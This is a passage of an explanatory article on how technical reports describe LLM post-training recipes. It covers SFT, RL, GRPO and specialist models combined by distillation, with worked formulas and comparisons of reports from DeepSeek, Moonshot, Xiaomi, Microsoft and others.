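# How technical reports describe post-training recipes, and why similar recipes can look different

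## What a post-training recipe is and what a technical report says about it

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pre-training, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but answers questions badly. Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant, or into an agent that can run commands and edit files. A post-training recipe is the sequence of steps that does this, along with the data, rewards, settings and intermediate models of each step. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often describe the recipe in a technical report, and they choose what to include.

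That freedom makes recipes hard to compare. In June 2026 Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who had built post-training recipes together at the nonprofit institute Ai2, discussed the latest reports in a podcast episode, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Two of the models they covered were Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5, from its competitor Zhipu. Lambert found their recipes rather similar and rather simple, with training on example responses followed by reinforcement learning. But he cautioned listeners about such comparisons, because how the labs "decided to present the information" was a big factor and the recipes "might actually be closer in reality".

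Lambert did not say what the recipes were closer to. He may have meant that K2.5 and GLM-5 resemble each other even more than their reports suggest. But he had just remarked that both reports contain less about specialists (copies of the model that developers train further on one domain, such as coding), so he may equally have meant that both resemble the other recipes of 2026, in which developers train several specialists and then combine them. Experienced readers have classified these reports differently. Earlier in the same conversation, Timbers had named both models among those whose papers discuss a specialist stage. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, the site where most open models appear, lists GLM-5 among the models trained with on-policy distillation, a technique that Lambert did not find in its recipe.

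### The training steps

Most recipes combine a few steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People used to write many of these responses. Lambert's impression is that developers now use few human-written responses and rely much more on text from other models.

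In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates a complete response or sequence of actions, called a rollout. Software gives each rollout a numerical score, the reward, and training makes high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Where the number comes from depends on the task. No program can test directly whether an answer is helpful or polite, so developers train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. People compare pairs of responses, and training raises the score of the response they prefer. In the usual formulation the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

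σ(r_A − r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. RL with such a reward model goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model only approximates human taste, and under long training a model can learn to produce text that scores well and that people dislike.

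Some tasks need no such approximation. A short script can compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run tests on a program the model wrote. Researchers call training on the results of such checks RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is often just 1 for a correct answer or passing code and 0 otherwise.

A reward still has to become an update of the model's parameters, and here reports name various algorithms. An older standard is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which keeps each update small and usually employs an extra network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek's reports made popular, does without the extra network. The model produces a group of G rollouts on the same prompt, and the algorithm measures each reward against the rest of the group:

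A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

The advantage A_i determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from rollout i. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Prompt difficulty therefore matters a good deal in GRPO, and a report that names the algorithm without describing the prompts omits important information.

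Finally, distillation trains one model, the student, on a signal from another, the teacher. In trace distillation, the teacher generates text and the student is trained on it with SFT. A developer who has access to the teacher's internal probabilities can instead train the student to match them. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student generates the text, and training moves its probabilities towards those the teacher assigns to the same tokens. According to Hugging Face, developers argue for OPD on the grounds that a teacher gives feedback on every token, while an RL reward is one number for a whole attempt.

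Lambert called the term distillation "horribly overloaded", and Timbers wanted to separate distilling another company's leading closed model from distilling specialists that the developer has trained itself. Both can take the form of SFT on a teacher's text, in which case the only difference is whose model wrote the text.

### How the usual recipe changed

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), the slides for the conversation, divides the history of recipes into four periods. Lambert made the slides with the help of AI and offers them mainly as a basis for discussion, so they are a better guide to a recipe's overall structure than to its settings.

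The starting point is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its recipe had three steps: SFT on human-written responses, training a reward model on human comparisons, and RL with PPO against that reward model. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which partly explains why others copied the recipe. Lambert observed that, four years later, developers had replaced almost every part of it.

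By 2024, recipes had more steps. Meta built Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round it trained a reward model, sampled several responses to every prompt, and used the reward model only to pick the best ones for SFT (rejection sampling). It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate RL run. Ai2's *Tulu 3* (2024), with Lambert as first author, had three stages: SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards, a term the paper coined. Lambert attributes this simpler recipe to organisation, since Ai2 wanted to beat Llama 3's results but could not expand its staff as Meta had. He thinks a team's structure strongly influences its recipe, and that papers never state this very explicitly.

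A month after Tülu 3, DeepSeek published the report on its V3 model. Lambert described V3's recipe as remarkably similar to Tülu 3's, with SFT followed by RL on rewards that a program could check. DeepSeek did not use "RLVR", Ai2's term for this kind of RL, so a search for the term would find only one of the two reports. Lambert allowed that the Tülu 3 paper may not have been out when DeepSeek's staff were writing.

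DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, made RL central to the recipe. DeepSeek first ran RL directly on the base model, without SFT, and used the resulting model, R1-Zero, to seed reasoning behaviour for the full run. The main model then went through a short SFT stage (the "cold start"), RL on reasoning tasks, a second SFT stage on filtered samples and a final round of RL. SFT had been generally useful in its own right, but as Timbers put it, it now mainly prepared the model for RL. DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes at about this time. Timbers was not convinced that this change reflected evidence, and suspected that some such changes owe more to fashion than to rigorous comparison.

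The pattern of 2026 is to train specialists and combine them. Each specialist starts as a copy of the model and goes through its own SFT and RL in one domain, and a consolidation step then combines the specialists into the single model that the developer releases. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) named the best-known version multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which each specialist acts as the teacher on prompts from its own domain. In March the Chinese company Kuaishou described a similar design in *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) under the heading "Specialize-then-Unify". In June Lambert and Timbers judged that MOPD was not yet universal but "surging". It has since spread to *Motif 3* (2026) in August and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) in November.

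Developers moved to training separate specialists for several reasons. When they mix mathematics, coding and agentic tasks in one RL run, improving one area eventually makes another worse. When they run the stages one after the other, the model tends to lose skills from earlier stages during later ones. Separate specialists avoid both problems until they are consolidated, and separate teams can build them in parallel. Hugging Face notes that the teachers are usually no larger than the student, since they are checkpoints (saved copies) of the same base model, and that they can teach it because each has had extra training in one domain.

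This history covers only published recipes. Lambert limited his account of the trend to "the people who share what their post-training details are". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have followed the same trend, or abandoned it earlier, without the public record showing it.

### Two meanings of "expert"

Many developers call their specialists "experts", but the word already had another meaning in the same documents. Most large open models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, and an MoE expert is a subnetwork inside a single model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, effectively activates 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026). A component called the router chooses which ones, so the model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token.

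The subnetworks need not specialize in subjects such as chemistry or French, though their name suggests that they do. Moonshot took care to spread tokens evenly across the 896 subnetworks. This keeps the hardware busy, but it does not prove that the subnetworks have developed clear specialisms, as the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 pointed out in *Kimi K3 发布 47 页技术报告，最有价值的创新点是这些*.

K3 also had nine specialist teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, according to two outside readings of the report, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* and Diogenes's study notes, *Kimi K3*. If they follow the usual pattern, each teacher is a complete copy of the model, with its own 896 MoE experts in every MoE layer. Those expert subnetworks are part of the architecture and are still used when someone runs K3, while the specialist teachers are part of the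 recipe and are not included in the released model.

Developers use different names for specialists. Xiaomi calls them domain teachers, Motif 3's developers call them specialists, Beam's developers write of an "agentic expert" and an "alignment expert", and the slides on Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 refer to specialist "climbs". "Specialist" is the least ambiguous word because, unlike "expert", it doesn't also mean a subnetwork.

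### What a technical report is

A technical report is a developer's description of a model it has released. It has no fixed format. The developer's own staff write it, and they often sign as a group. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on its K2 model, is signed "Kimi Team". The report may come out after the model. Moonshot launched its later model K3 on July 16, 2026 with a post, *Kimi K3* (2026), which left further technical details to "our coming report". The weights and the 47-page report followed on July 27.

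A report's text may also change after publication. Timbers recalled that after R1 came out, DeepSeek's staff added a remark to the V3 report that one could train domain specialists and then combine them. DeepSeek later did so. Anyone using a report to date an idea therefore has to check which version they are reading.

Outside referees read a peer-reviewed paper before it is published and can ask for a missing number or a clearer figure. Most technical reports are never peer reviewed, though a few are later. *KEEP* (2026), a paper on making MoE models smaller, cites Tülu 3 as a paper from the Second Conference on Language Modeling in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was published in the journal *Nature*. While preparing the slides, Lambert found a diagram of R1's whole recipe that he hadn't seen before, and he guessed that DeepSeek had added it for the journal. If he is right, peer review helped shape the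 standard picture of the most influential recipe of 2025.

A model card is shorter and more practical, and accompanies the weights on the download page. Moonshot AI's card for K3, *Kimi K3*, introduces the model, lists its key features and links to the full report. Sometimes the card is the only document a developer publishes. In August 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1, which merged its reasoning and non-reasoning models into one. Lambert says everyone who has tried this found such a model very hard to train, but DeepSeek published no full report, so he and Timbers had only the model card to go on.

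Developers also differ in how much they release alongside a report. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, distinguishes open weights from open source, which adds the training data and the code. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are open-weight, while Ai2's Olmo and Tülu are open-source. With Tülu 3, Ai2 released its data, code, training recipes, infrastructure and evaluation framework, so readers can check the paper against the files. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between, with much but not all of their data public. Kimi K3 is closer to the open-weight end. Moonshot published several pieces of its infrastructure along with the weights, but as the journalist 许有阳 (2026) noted in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, it did not make all of the training data, the reward models or the full training pipeline public.

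The programmer Tim Rots wrote an independent implementation of K3 from Moonshot's published report, which gives an idea of how much an outsider can rebuild from a good report. Rots (2026), in *Kimi K3*, counts 2.778 trillion parameters, with 104.1 billion used per token. Moonshot reports 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion. The totals nearly match, even though Rots had to find defaults for nine fields that Moonshot's architecture table leaves unspecified. For post-training, the repository contains formulas and schedulers but no program that carries out SFT or RL. It also cannot reproduce any benchmark score, because Moonshot's data and in-house tests are not available.

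With an architecture, at least, the reader has a check. Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters. The weights do not reveal how many specialists a developer trained on the way, or in what order the RL stages ran. For those facts the reader depends on the developer's description, and descriptions differ most on the following points:

- How many specialists there were, and in which domains. NVIDIA spends some fifteen pages of its Nemotron 3 Ultra report on them, by Lambert's count, while other developers barely mention the subject.
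- The consolidation step. Developers may combine specialists by trace distillation, by on-policy distillation or with the help of a further RL run, and they do not always use the same name for the same procedure.
- RL stages, which one report may present as a single run over many domains and another as a row of separate boxes in a diagram.
- The data mixture, meaning the share of prompts or tokens that each domain receives in a training step, along with the filters that decide which prompts stay in.
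- Which models served as teachers, and whether they came from the developer's own training line or from another company.

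## How many specialist models a report counts, and in which domains

Microsoft counts three specialists behind its model MAI-Thinking-1, Motif 3's developers count seven, and Reflection, which made Beam, counts two. These numbers are a poor measure of how finely each developer divided its post-training, because the developers don't count the same thing. A specialist may cover one domain, one domain at one level of reasoning effort, or eight domains in a single training run.

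### How developers train a specialist

Each specialist starts from a shared checkpoint and goes through SFT and then RL, with prompts and a reward suited to its domain. DeepSeek (2026) used this sequence for its V4 models. SFT gave each specialist basic competence, and RL with GRPO then improved it. Where answers were easy to check, the reward came from rules or test cases. For other tasks, DeepSeek prepared grading rubrics and had the model grade responses itself, so that RL improved its grading along with its answers.

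Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes much the same arrangement. All three specialists share one RL recipe but differ in their prompts and in what they are rewarded for.

Developers branch off their specialists at different points, however. In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, *Motif 3* and StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the developers copy the model after general SFT. Microsoft and Reflection copy an earlier checkpoint, from the end of mid-training, a phase in which developers continue pre-training on selected material such as code, mathematics and long documents. Specialists that branch off earlier share less post-training. Microsoft's shared checkpoint had not been trained on any written-out chains of reasoning, so the model had to develop its reasoning during RL.

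Not every specialist is trained with RL. Motif trained its software-engineering teacher with SFT alone. The developers built tasks from pull requests (proposed changes to public code), collected models' attempts at them, and kept only the attempts that passed the tests and had not copied the original fix. Xiaomi also allows for teachers trained with either SFT or RL. A model counts as a specialist because of the domain it covers and its later use as a teacher, regardless of how it was trained.

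### Why they train them separately

Motif's developers had 13 groups of tasks, each with its own way of checking answers, and decided against training one model on all of them at once. Some checks take much longer than others. A terminal task in Motif's training may run for an hour, while software can compare two mathematical expressions quickly. Rewards also vary more in some domains than in others. If a model learns unrelated tasks together, a fault in one reward can spoil its progress on the rest.

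How much the slow tasks matter depends on the training software. Motif's system discards a rollout once it is more than one update old, and it waits when the next batch is not ready. Reflection's system accepts older rollouts, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. The tokens it trains on are on average five versions behind the current model, and each kind of task has its own deadline. This let Reflection keep tasks of very different lengths in one run. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly one update in five included at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours. Part of the difference between seven specialists and two may therefore come from engineering rather than from views about which skills belong together.

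According to StepFun, a single generalist trained on everything often loses expertise in particular domains, while a collection of separate models becomes too expensive to keep improving. StepFun therefore alternates between training specialists and merging them back into one model. Microsoft AI trained its three specialists separately so that it could develop them in parallel.

The evidence that joint training harms skills with checkable answers is limited. Motif's developers give their reasons, but their account of post-training includes no joint run for comparison. Reflection trained a model in eight areas in one run and saw little interference. For about a quarter of that run, the model practised only mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its scores on software-engineering benchmarks held steady. It then practised only software engineering for a further 13 per cent of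 the run, without getting worse at science or programming contests. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the run included any search tasks.

This is a single run with no control, and the SFT before it had covered all the domains, including search, so RL may have strengthened search skills the model already had. But Microsoft found something similar when it added science and mathematics problems to the RL run of its agentic specialist. The added problems made training more stable and improved performance on software engineering and tool use. The agentic tasks neither helped nor hurt the model on single-answer science problems.

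If these results are typical, a developer could merge its mathematics and coding specialists into one with little loss in performance, so a recipe with fewer specialists is not necessarily cruder. Some developers have merged theirs.

### What the published numbers refer to

The table gives the numbers together with the things they count. For Kimi K3 it relies on the two outside readings of Moonshot's report.

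| Report | Number | What it counts and covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, on V4 | More than ten | Teacher models for one student. Mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and instruction following appear as examples |
| Outside readings of Kimi K3 | Nine | Teachers, one for each pairing of three domains with three levels of reasoning effort |
| *Motif 3* | Seven | Teachers for agentic tool use; professional work; software engineering; long documents and abstention; mathematics; code and science; chat |
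| StepFun | Seven areas; number of models not given with the list | Mathematics, code, STEM, tool use, long-context understanding, human preference, agentic reasoning |
| Microsoft AI | Three | Specialists for STEM and competitive programming; agentic coding and tool use; helpfulness and safety |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Two | An agentic expert that covers eight areas, and an alignment expert |

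STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, though StepFun lists mathematics separately. Abstention means declining to answer a question that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

In StepFun's report, the number of specialists a reader counts can depend on the page. StepFun lists seven areas for its specialists' RL. Its general SFT, just before, covers nine domains, including logic and general question answering, which are not on the RL list. In the batch settings for RL, StepFun distinguishes only three kinds of task: reasoning, human preference and tool use. All three counts are correct, but none is necessarily the number of specialist models, since one model could have covered two areas.

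Motif's developers are more explicit about the conversion from task types to models. They grouped their 13 task types into six RL runs, giving a type its own run when it was large enough and combining types with similar tasks and rewards. The software-engineering teacher, trained by SFT, brings the total to seven teachers. If they had reported task types, as StepFun reports areas, the count would have been at least 13 for the same recipe.

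DeepSeek's number is the hardest to interpret. Its report on the previous model, V3.2, gives six specialised domains, and the V4 report has "more than ten teacher models". The increase could come from dividing the work into more domains, or from V4's three reasoning modes, in which the model answers without visible deliberation, reasons first, or reasons at maximum length. DeepSeek trained distinct specialists for different modes, with a different penalty for long output and a different limit on the length of text in each. Six domains in three modes would allow up to 18 teachers without any new domain. The V4 report lists domains only as examples and doesn't say whether every domain had a specialist for every mode.

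### One set of training runs, three truthful numbers

An invented case makes the arithmetic plain. A developer wants specialists in mathematics, coding and web search. In each domain it runs RL at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with a separate model for each level. Some weeks later it has a better starting checkpoint, so it trains every teacher once more. The total is

3 domains × 3 effort levels × 2 versions = 18 models.

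The developer can truthfully report that it trained specialists in three domains, that nine teachers contributed to the final model (if it used only the newer versions), or that it trained 18 teachers during the project. But a reader who compares "three specialists" in this report with "18 teachers" in another would conclude that the two developers worked very differently.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nine teachers, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels. Reflection also wanted a model that can reason briefly or at length, but it made the effort level an input to the model. During RL, this setting determined how many tokens the model could use before the system cut it off. A single agentic expert learned the whole range of effort levels, so Reflection didn't need a separate expert for each one. If Moonshot had done the same, K3 would have had three teachers instead of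 nine.

The two recipes really do differ here, because a separate teacher for each effort level can have its own length penalty and training schedule, while a single teacher has to adjust its behaviour to a number in the prompt. But this is a difference in how reasoning length is controlled, and it doesn't show how finely either company divided up subjects.

The number of versions each specialist went through is harder to see. Microsoft's science and mathematics specialist came from a long RL run that the company restarted several times, either because training had become unstable or because a better base model had become available. Each time, Microsoft collected successful rollouts from the existing run, fine-tuned a mid-trained checkpoint on them, and resumed RL from there. The restarted model has none of the old model's parameters, only behaviour learned from its text. Microsoft still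 counts one specialist, which is reasonable because the work continues where it left off.

The number of specialists also depends on whether a report counts checkpoints separately. For two of its three specialists, Microsoft drew the final model's training text from several checkpoints of each run, favoring later ones. In earlier experiments, it had found that text from a range of strong checkpoints worked better than text from the last one alone. Microsoft counts each line of training as one specialist, so a developer who counted each contributing checkpoint as a teacher would report more than three.

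### When one specialist does the work of five

Beam's agentic expert covers eight areas: mathematics, science, contest programming, software engineering, command-line work, web search, the use of other tools, and professional work. Motif's developers used five teachers for most of these areas: one for mathematics, one for code and science, one for software engineering, one for agentic tool use, and one for professional work. Their other two teachers, one for chat and one for long documents with abstention, correspond roughly to Beam's alignment expert, which was trained to converse, follow instructions, stay faithful to long documents, and admit when it doesn't know something.

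The lists of skills are quite similar, and the counts of two and seven come mostly from how each developer grouped the skills. But similar lists do not make the training equivalent. In Reflection's run, all eight areas changed the same parameters, so training on science problems could help with web search. Motif's mathematics teacher was not trained on terminal tasks during its RL run, so any benefit between those two skills had to come from the shared SFT before it or the merger afterwards.

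Reflection also changed the mixture of tasks five times during its single run. The long stretches on science and then on software engineering resemble training two specialists in succession, except that the second began with everything the first had learned. A developer that counted phases separately could have described the agentic expert as several models.

Reports assign some of the same skills to different specialists, so comparing specialists by name alone would miss these matches. Microsoft puts competitive programming in its STEM specialist and also used the problems in its agentic run. Motif has one teacher for competitive programming and scientific computing, while Reflection includes competitive programming in its agentic expert. Motif also has one teacher for abstention and long documents, whereas Microsoft trains abstention under honesty in its helpfulness and safety specialist.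 Some skills are taught by more than one specialist, as in Beam's consolidation step, where both experts teach instruction following.

### What a reader can infer from the count

The number of specialists gives some information about how a developer divides the work, particularly when the developer also explains where the boundaries lie. However, different counts can hide an important boundary that developers share. Microsoft has three specialists, Reflection has two and Motif's developers have seven, but all three train conversation, instruction following and safety in a different specialist from mathematics and software engineering. Microsoft and Reflection both note that performance in the first three areas is difficult to verify by program, and they rely much more there on judgements by people, or by models that imitate people. Reflection also kept these runs shorter so that staff could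 inspect the model and adjust its training.

A boundary between specialists can also be weak evidence that their skills conflict. Some of the sharpest conflicts occur within a single specialist. Microsoft and Reflection, for example, train safety and helpfulness in the same model, although safety may require refusing a request that helpfulness calls for answering. This makes sense because a developer with one specialist that always refused and another that always complied would still have to choose between them for each request. Microsoft builds that choice into the reward by giving the lowest possible score to any response that breaks its safety policy, however well written. Conversely, a developer may train compatible skills in separate specialists because two groups of staff wanted to work at the same time.

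The number of specialists is close to useless for estimating how much compute training took. An update in one of Microsoft's RL runs can use up to 12,000 rollouts, about ten times the largest batch in Motif's runs, where batches range from 256 to 1,152. Microsoft's three specialists may well have taken more compute than Motif's seven. Checking this would require the number of updates and the length of the rollouts, but Motif's developers say only that the number of steps varied by domain.

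Reflection, which has two experts, gives more detail about scale. According to its introduction, the main RL run generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. The infrastructure chapter gives a figure of more than 80 million for twelve production jobs, and 100 million for the broader campaign, which includes preparatory experiments and the consolidation step. The two passages evidently define the run differently, but either figure indicates the effort better than the number of experts does.

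Each additional teacher adds some work when the developer combines them, because every teacher has to be available to evaluate the student's text. DeepSeek keeps the weights of all its teachers in central storage and loads each one only when needed. It writes that this lets its software support an "effectively unbounded number of teachers". A developer without such software has a practical reason to stop at two or three teachers, regardless of the skills involved.

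### A sentence for all teachers, or a paragraph for each

Reports also differ in how much they say about each specialist. NVIDIA describes the teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra over about fifteen pages, while StepFun introduces its specialists in a single sentence, stating that they started from a common SFT model and went through domain-specific RL in seven areas. Readers can't tell from this sentence alone how many models there were, which prompts each received or how StepFun scored them.

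*Motif 3* has a table of the seven teachers and a paragraph on each, with enough detail that another developer could try to build something similar. The agentic teacher had at most 100 turns to finish a terminal task and received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no credit for partial progress. The professional-work teacher produced spreadsheets, slides and written reports. A model compared each document with a reference twice, swapping the order, because such judges can favour whichever document comes first. For Korean conversation, the chat teacher received no reward if its answer broke a single rule, such as by mixing in English needlessly, and the highest reward for acceptable answers of between 512 and 1,023 tokens. The chapter does not list the 13 task types individually.

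Later parts of StepFun's report make the contrast less stark. They describe how rules check answers in logic, instruction following and code, how a model checks answers in STEM subjects, and how another model compares open-ended responses with a fixed reference. They also give the sources of the data for mathematics, tool use, coding agents and search. Motif's developers present much of the same information under individual teachers. StepFun organises it by reward and data source, so a reader cannot tell how much applies to the specialists and how much to the RL that follows their merger. A reader who compared only the passages on specialists would overestimate the difference between the two recipes.

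The longer descriptions allow comparisons that names and counts do not. For example, Motif and Reflection both trained their models to admit ignorance, but their rewards set different thresholds for answering. Motif's reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partly correct one, 0.333 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Leaving partial answers aside, a model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p if it answers and 0.333 if it declines. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward once p exceeds about one third. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Reflection's reward as 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong one, which raises the threshold to one half.

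Microsoft AI describes a reward with five grades, from confident and correct down to confident and wrong, but doesn't give the numerical weights, so readers can't calculate the reward's threshold. None of StepFun's seven areas is called honesty or abstention, but its reward for open-ended tasks gives zero to responses with overconfident claims or invented citations. Its model therefore gets some training of this kind without a dedicated specialist.

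## How specialists are combined, and when differently named methods are the same

Once a developer has trained its specialists, it has to combine their skills in one model. It can train a student on text the specialists have written, or have the specialists score every token the student writes. It can also run RL on prompts from all the domains together, or do arithmetic on the specialists' weights. Under certain conditions, several of these methods have exactly the same final model as their target, although developers tend to present them as rivals. Many recipes also contain two or three of them under a single name.

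### Training on the specialists' text

With several specialists, trace distillation means that the developer collects answers from each one in its own domain, discards the bad answers, and runs SFT on the rest. Microsoft AI built the final MAI-Thinking-1 this way. DeepSeek did the same for V3.2 and then ran mixed RL, a single RL run on prompts from many domains. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Xiaomi, cites V3.2 as its example of trace distillation but calls the method off-policy fine-tuning. "Off-policy" means that the student learns from text it did not write.

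To compare this with other methods it helps to write down what SFT minimises. Let T(v) and S(v) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a possible next token v. On text that the teacher has written, SFT on average minimises the forward KL divergence,

D(T‖S) = Σ_v T(v) log (T(v) / S(v)),

plus a term that depends only on the teacher and that training cannot change. A KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. Here the teacher's probabilities do the weighting, so the student pays most for neglecting tokens that the teacher often writes.

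Filtering a specialist's answers changes what the student learns to imitate. If the specialist solves a problem in six attempts out of ten and the developer keeps only the correct attempts, the student trains only on those six. Discarding incorrect answers therefore has some of the same effect as an RL reward, even in a recipe that uses only SFT.

The main weakness of trace distillation is that the student is trained to continue the specialists' text, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake may then lead to a situation that was rare in the training text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

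### Training on the student's text

On-policy distillation (OPD) avoids exposure bias because the student writes the text. Training minimises the reverse KL divergence, in which the student's probabilities do the weighting:

D(S‖T) = Σ_v S(v) log (S(v) / T(v)).

Suppose that only three tokens are possible at some position.

| Token | Student | Teacher | log(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.336 |
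| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.405 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 |

The reverse KL is 0.5 × (−0.336) + 0.3 × 0.405 + 0.2 × 0.693, or about 0.092. The forward KL for the same numbers is about 0.085. The two values are close here, but training on one or the other can produce different students when the student cannot copy the teacher perfectly. If a teacher solves a problem by two methods equally often, forward KL pushes the student to keep both, while reverse KL lets it use only one.

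Computing the sum exactly takes the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, and DeepSeek V4's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. A cheaper version looks only at the token y_t that the student actually wrote at position t and uses

A_t = log (T(y_t) / S(y_t))

as the advantage in an ordinary RL update. If the student wrote token A, the advantage is +0.336 and the token becomes more likely. If it wrote C, the advantage is −0.693 and the token becomes less likely. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, the advantages average −0.092, which is the reverse KL with its sign reversed. For a given piece of preceding text, the sampled version and the full version push the student in the same direction on average.

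However, a single sample gives a noisy estimate. In this example, the standard deviation of the advantage is about 0.44, nearly five times the size of its mean. DeepSeek says it used the full vocabulary in V4 because this noise often makes training unstable. To make that practical, its software stores the output of each teacher's last layer, which is much smaller than the full list of probabilities, and recomputes the probabilities during training. Other developers use top-k distillation, which matches only the teacher's most probable tokens, perhaps 64.

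Developers disagree about which version works best. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports that matching the full distribution or the top tokens never beat the sampled version in preliminary experiments and did consistently worse on some agentic benchmarks. Ma and colleagues found the two about equal, with a slight advantage for sampling. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes better results from top-k distillation for a small document-reading model, and suggests that the student, with only 0.8 billion parameters, may have needed the richer signal. These recipes do differ in how training reaches its target, but the target is the same, because a perfect copy of the teacher would minimise the loss in every version.

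### One name for two objectives

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), each specialist teaches on prompts from its own domain. Xiaomi's original version, for MiMo-V2-Flash, has a further ingredient. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the advantage is by default

A_t = log (T_d(y_t) / S(y_t)) + α A_outcome,

where T_d is the teacher for the prompt's domain and A_outcome comes from an ordinary RL reward, such as whether the final answer is correct. So the student learns from its teachers and from mixed RL in the same update. With α at zero this would be pure distillation, and with a very large α it would be close to mixed RL with a little distillation. Xiaomi gives no value for α alongside the formula.

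Most later descriptions of MOPD leave out the outcome reward. Ma and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, define the method by the reverse KL alone. NVIDIA's formula has no outcome reward either, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes merging twelve specialists, explicitly states that the KL term is the whole objective. A developer who tried to copy MiMo's recipe from the name alone would probably omit the outcome reward.

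The MiMo recipe also begins with trace distillation, although Xiaomi does not present it that way. Before training the teachers, Xiaomi fine-tuned the model on millions of samples whose responses came from its own domain-specialised checkpoints. In its overview, Xiaomi contrasts MOPD with methods that build a fixed dataset from experts' outputs. That contrast is accurate for the final stage, but the full recipe uses both approaches.

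### What DeepSeek changed between V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek describes V4's pipeline as largely the same as V3.2's, with one critical substitution: OPD entirely replaced the mixed RL stage. The objective is

L(θ) = Σ_i w_i D(π_θ ‖ π_i),

where π_θ is the student, π_i is specialist i, and w_i is the weight that DeepSeek gives that specialist.

If the formula were applied literally, every specialist would score every response. The best student would then be the weighted geometric mean of the specialists' distributions, rescaled to sum to one. For example, if a mathematics specialist gave three tokens the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a coding specialist gave them (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), equal weights would produce about (0.36, 0.27, 0.36), which is unlike either specialist's distribution.

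DeepSeek's accompanying text suggests a different procedure, in which the student learns from whichever specialist is relevant to the task, such as the mathematics expert for mathematics. Its software also sorts the training samples by teacher, which makes sense if each sample has only one teacher. On this reading, w_i mostly sets how much each domain counts, and V4's consolidation step is the same as MiMo's except that it uses the full vocabulary and has no outcome reward. NVIDIA's formula makes the connection easier to see because it averages each specialist's term over prompts from that specialist's domain.

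It is less clear how much of V3.2's recipe V4 kept, because DeepSeek does not state which checkpoint V4's student started from. If only the mixed RL stage changed, the student had already learned from the specialists' text before OPD began, and V4's recipe is trace distillation followed by OPD. But DeepSeek's introduction describes only two stages, training the experts and distilling them, which suggests a simpler recipe. The published description is consistent with both readings.

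DeepSeek says it prefers OPD because this method avoids the performance loss that developers often see with mixed RL and weight merging. Its description of the post-training pipeline includes no experiment comparing the three methods.

### When mixed RL and distillation have the same target

Mixed RL has no teachers at all, so it looks very different from distillation. With one common form of RL, however, the two have the same optimum. For a prompt x, KL-regularised RL maximises

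E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses y from the model π, r is the reward, and π_ref is a fixed reference model, often the checkpoint at which RL began. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference. Now define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the reference model with its high-reward responses made more likely. Substituting it into the objective and rearranging gives

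β log Z(x) − β D(π ‖ π*).

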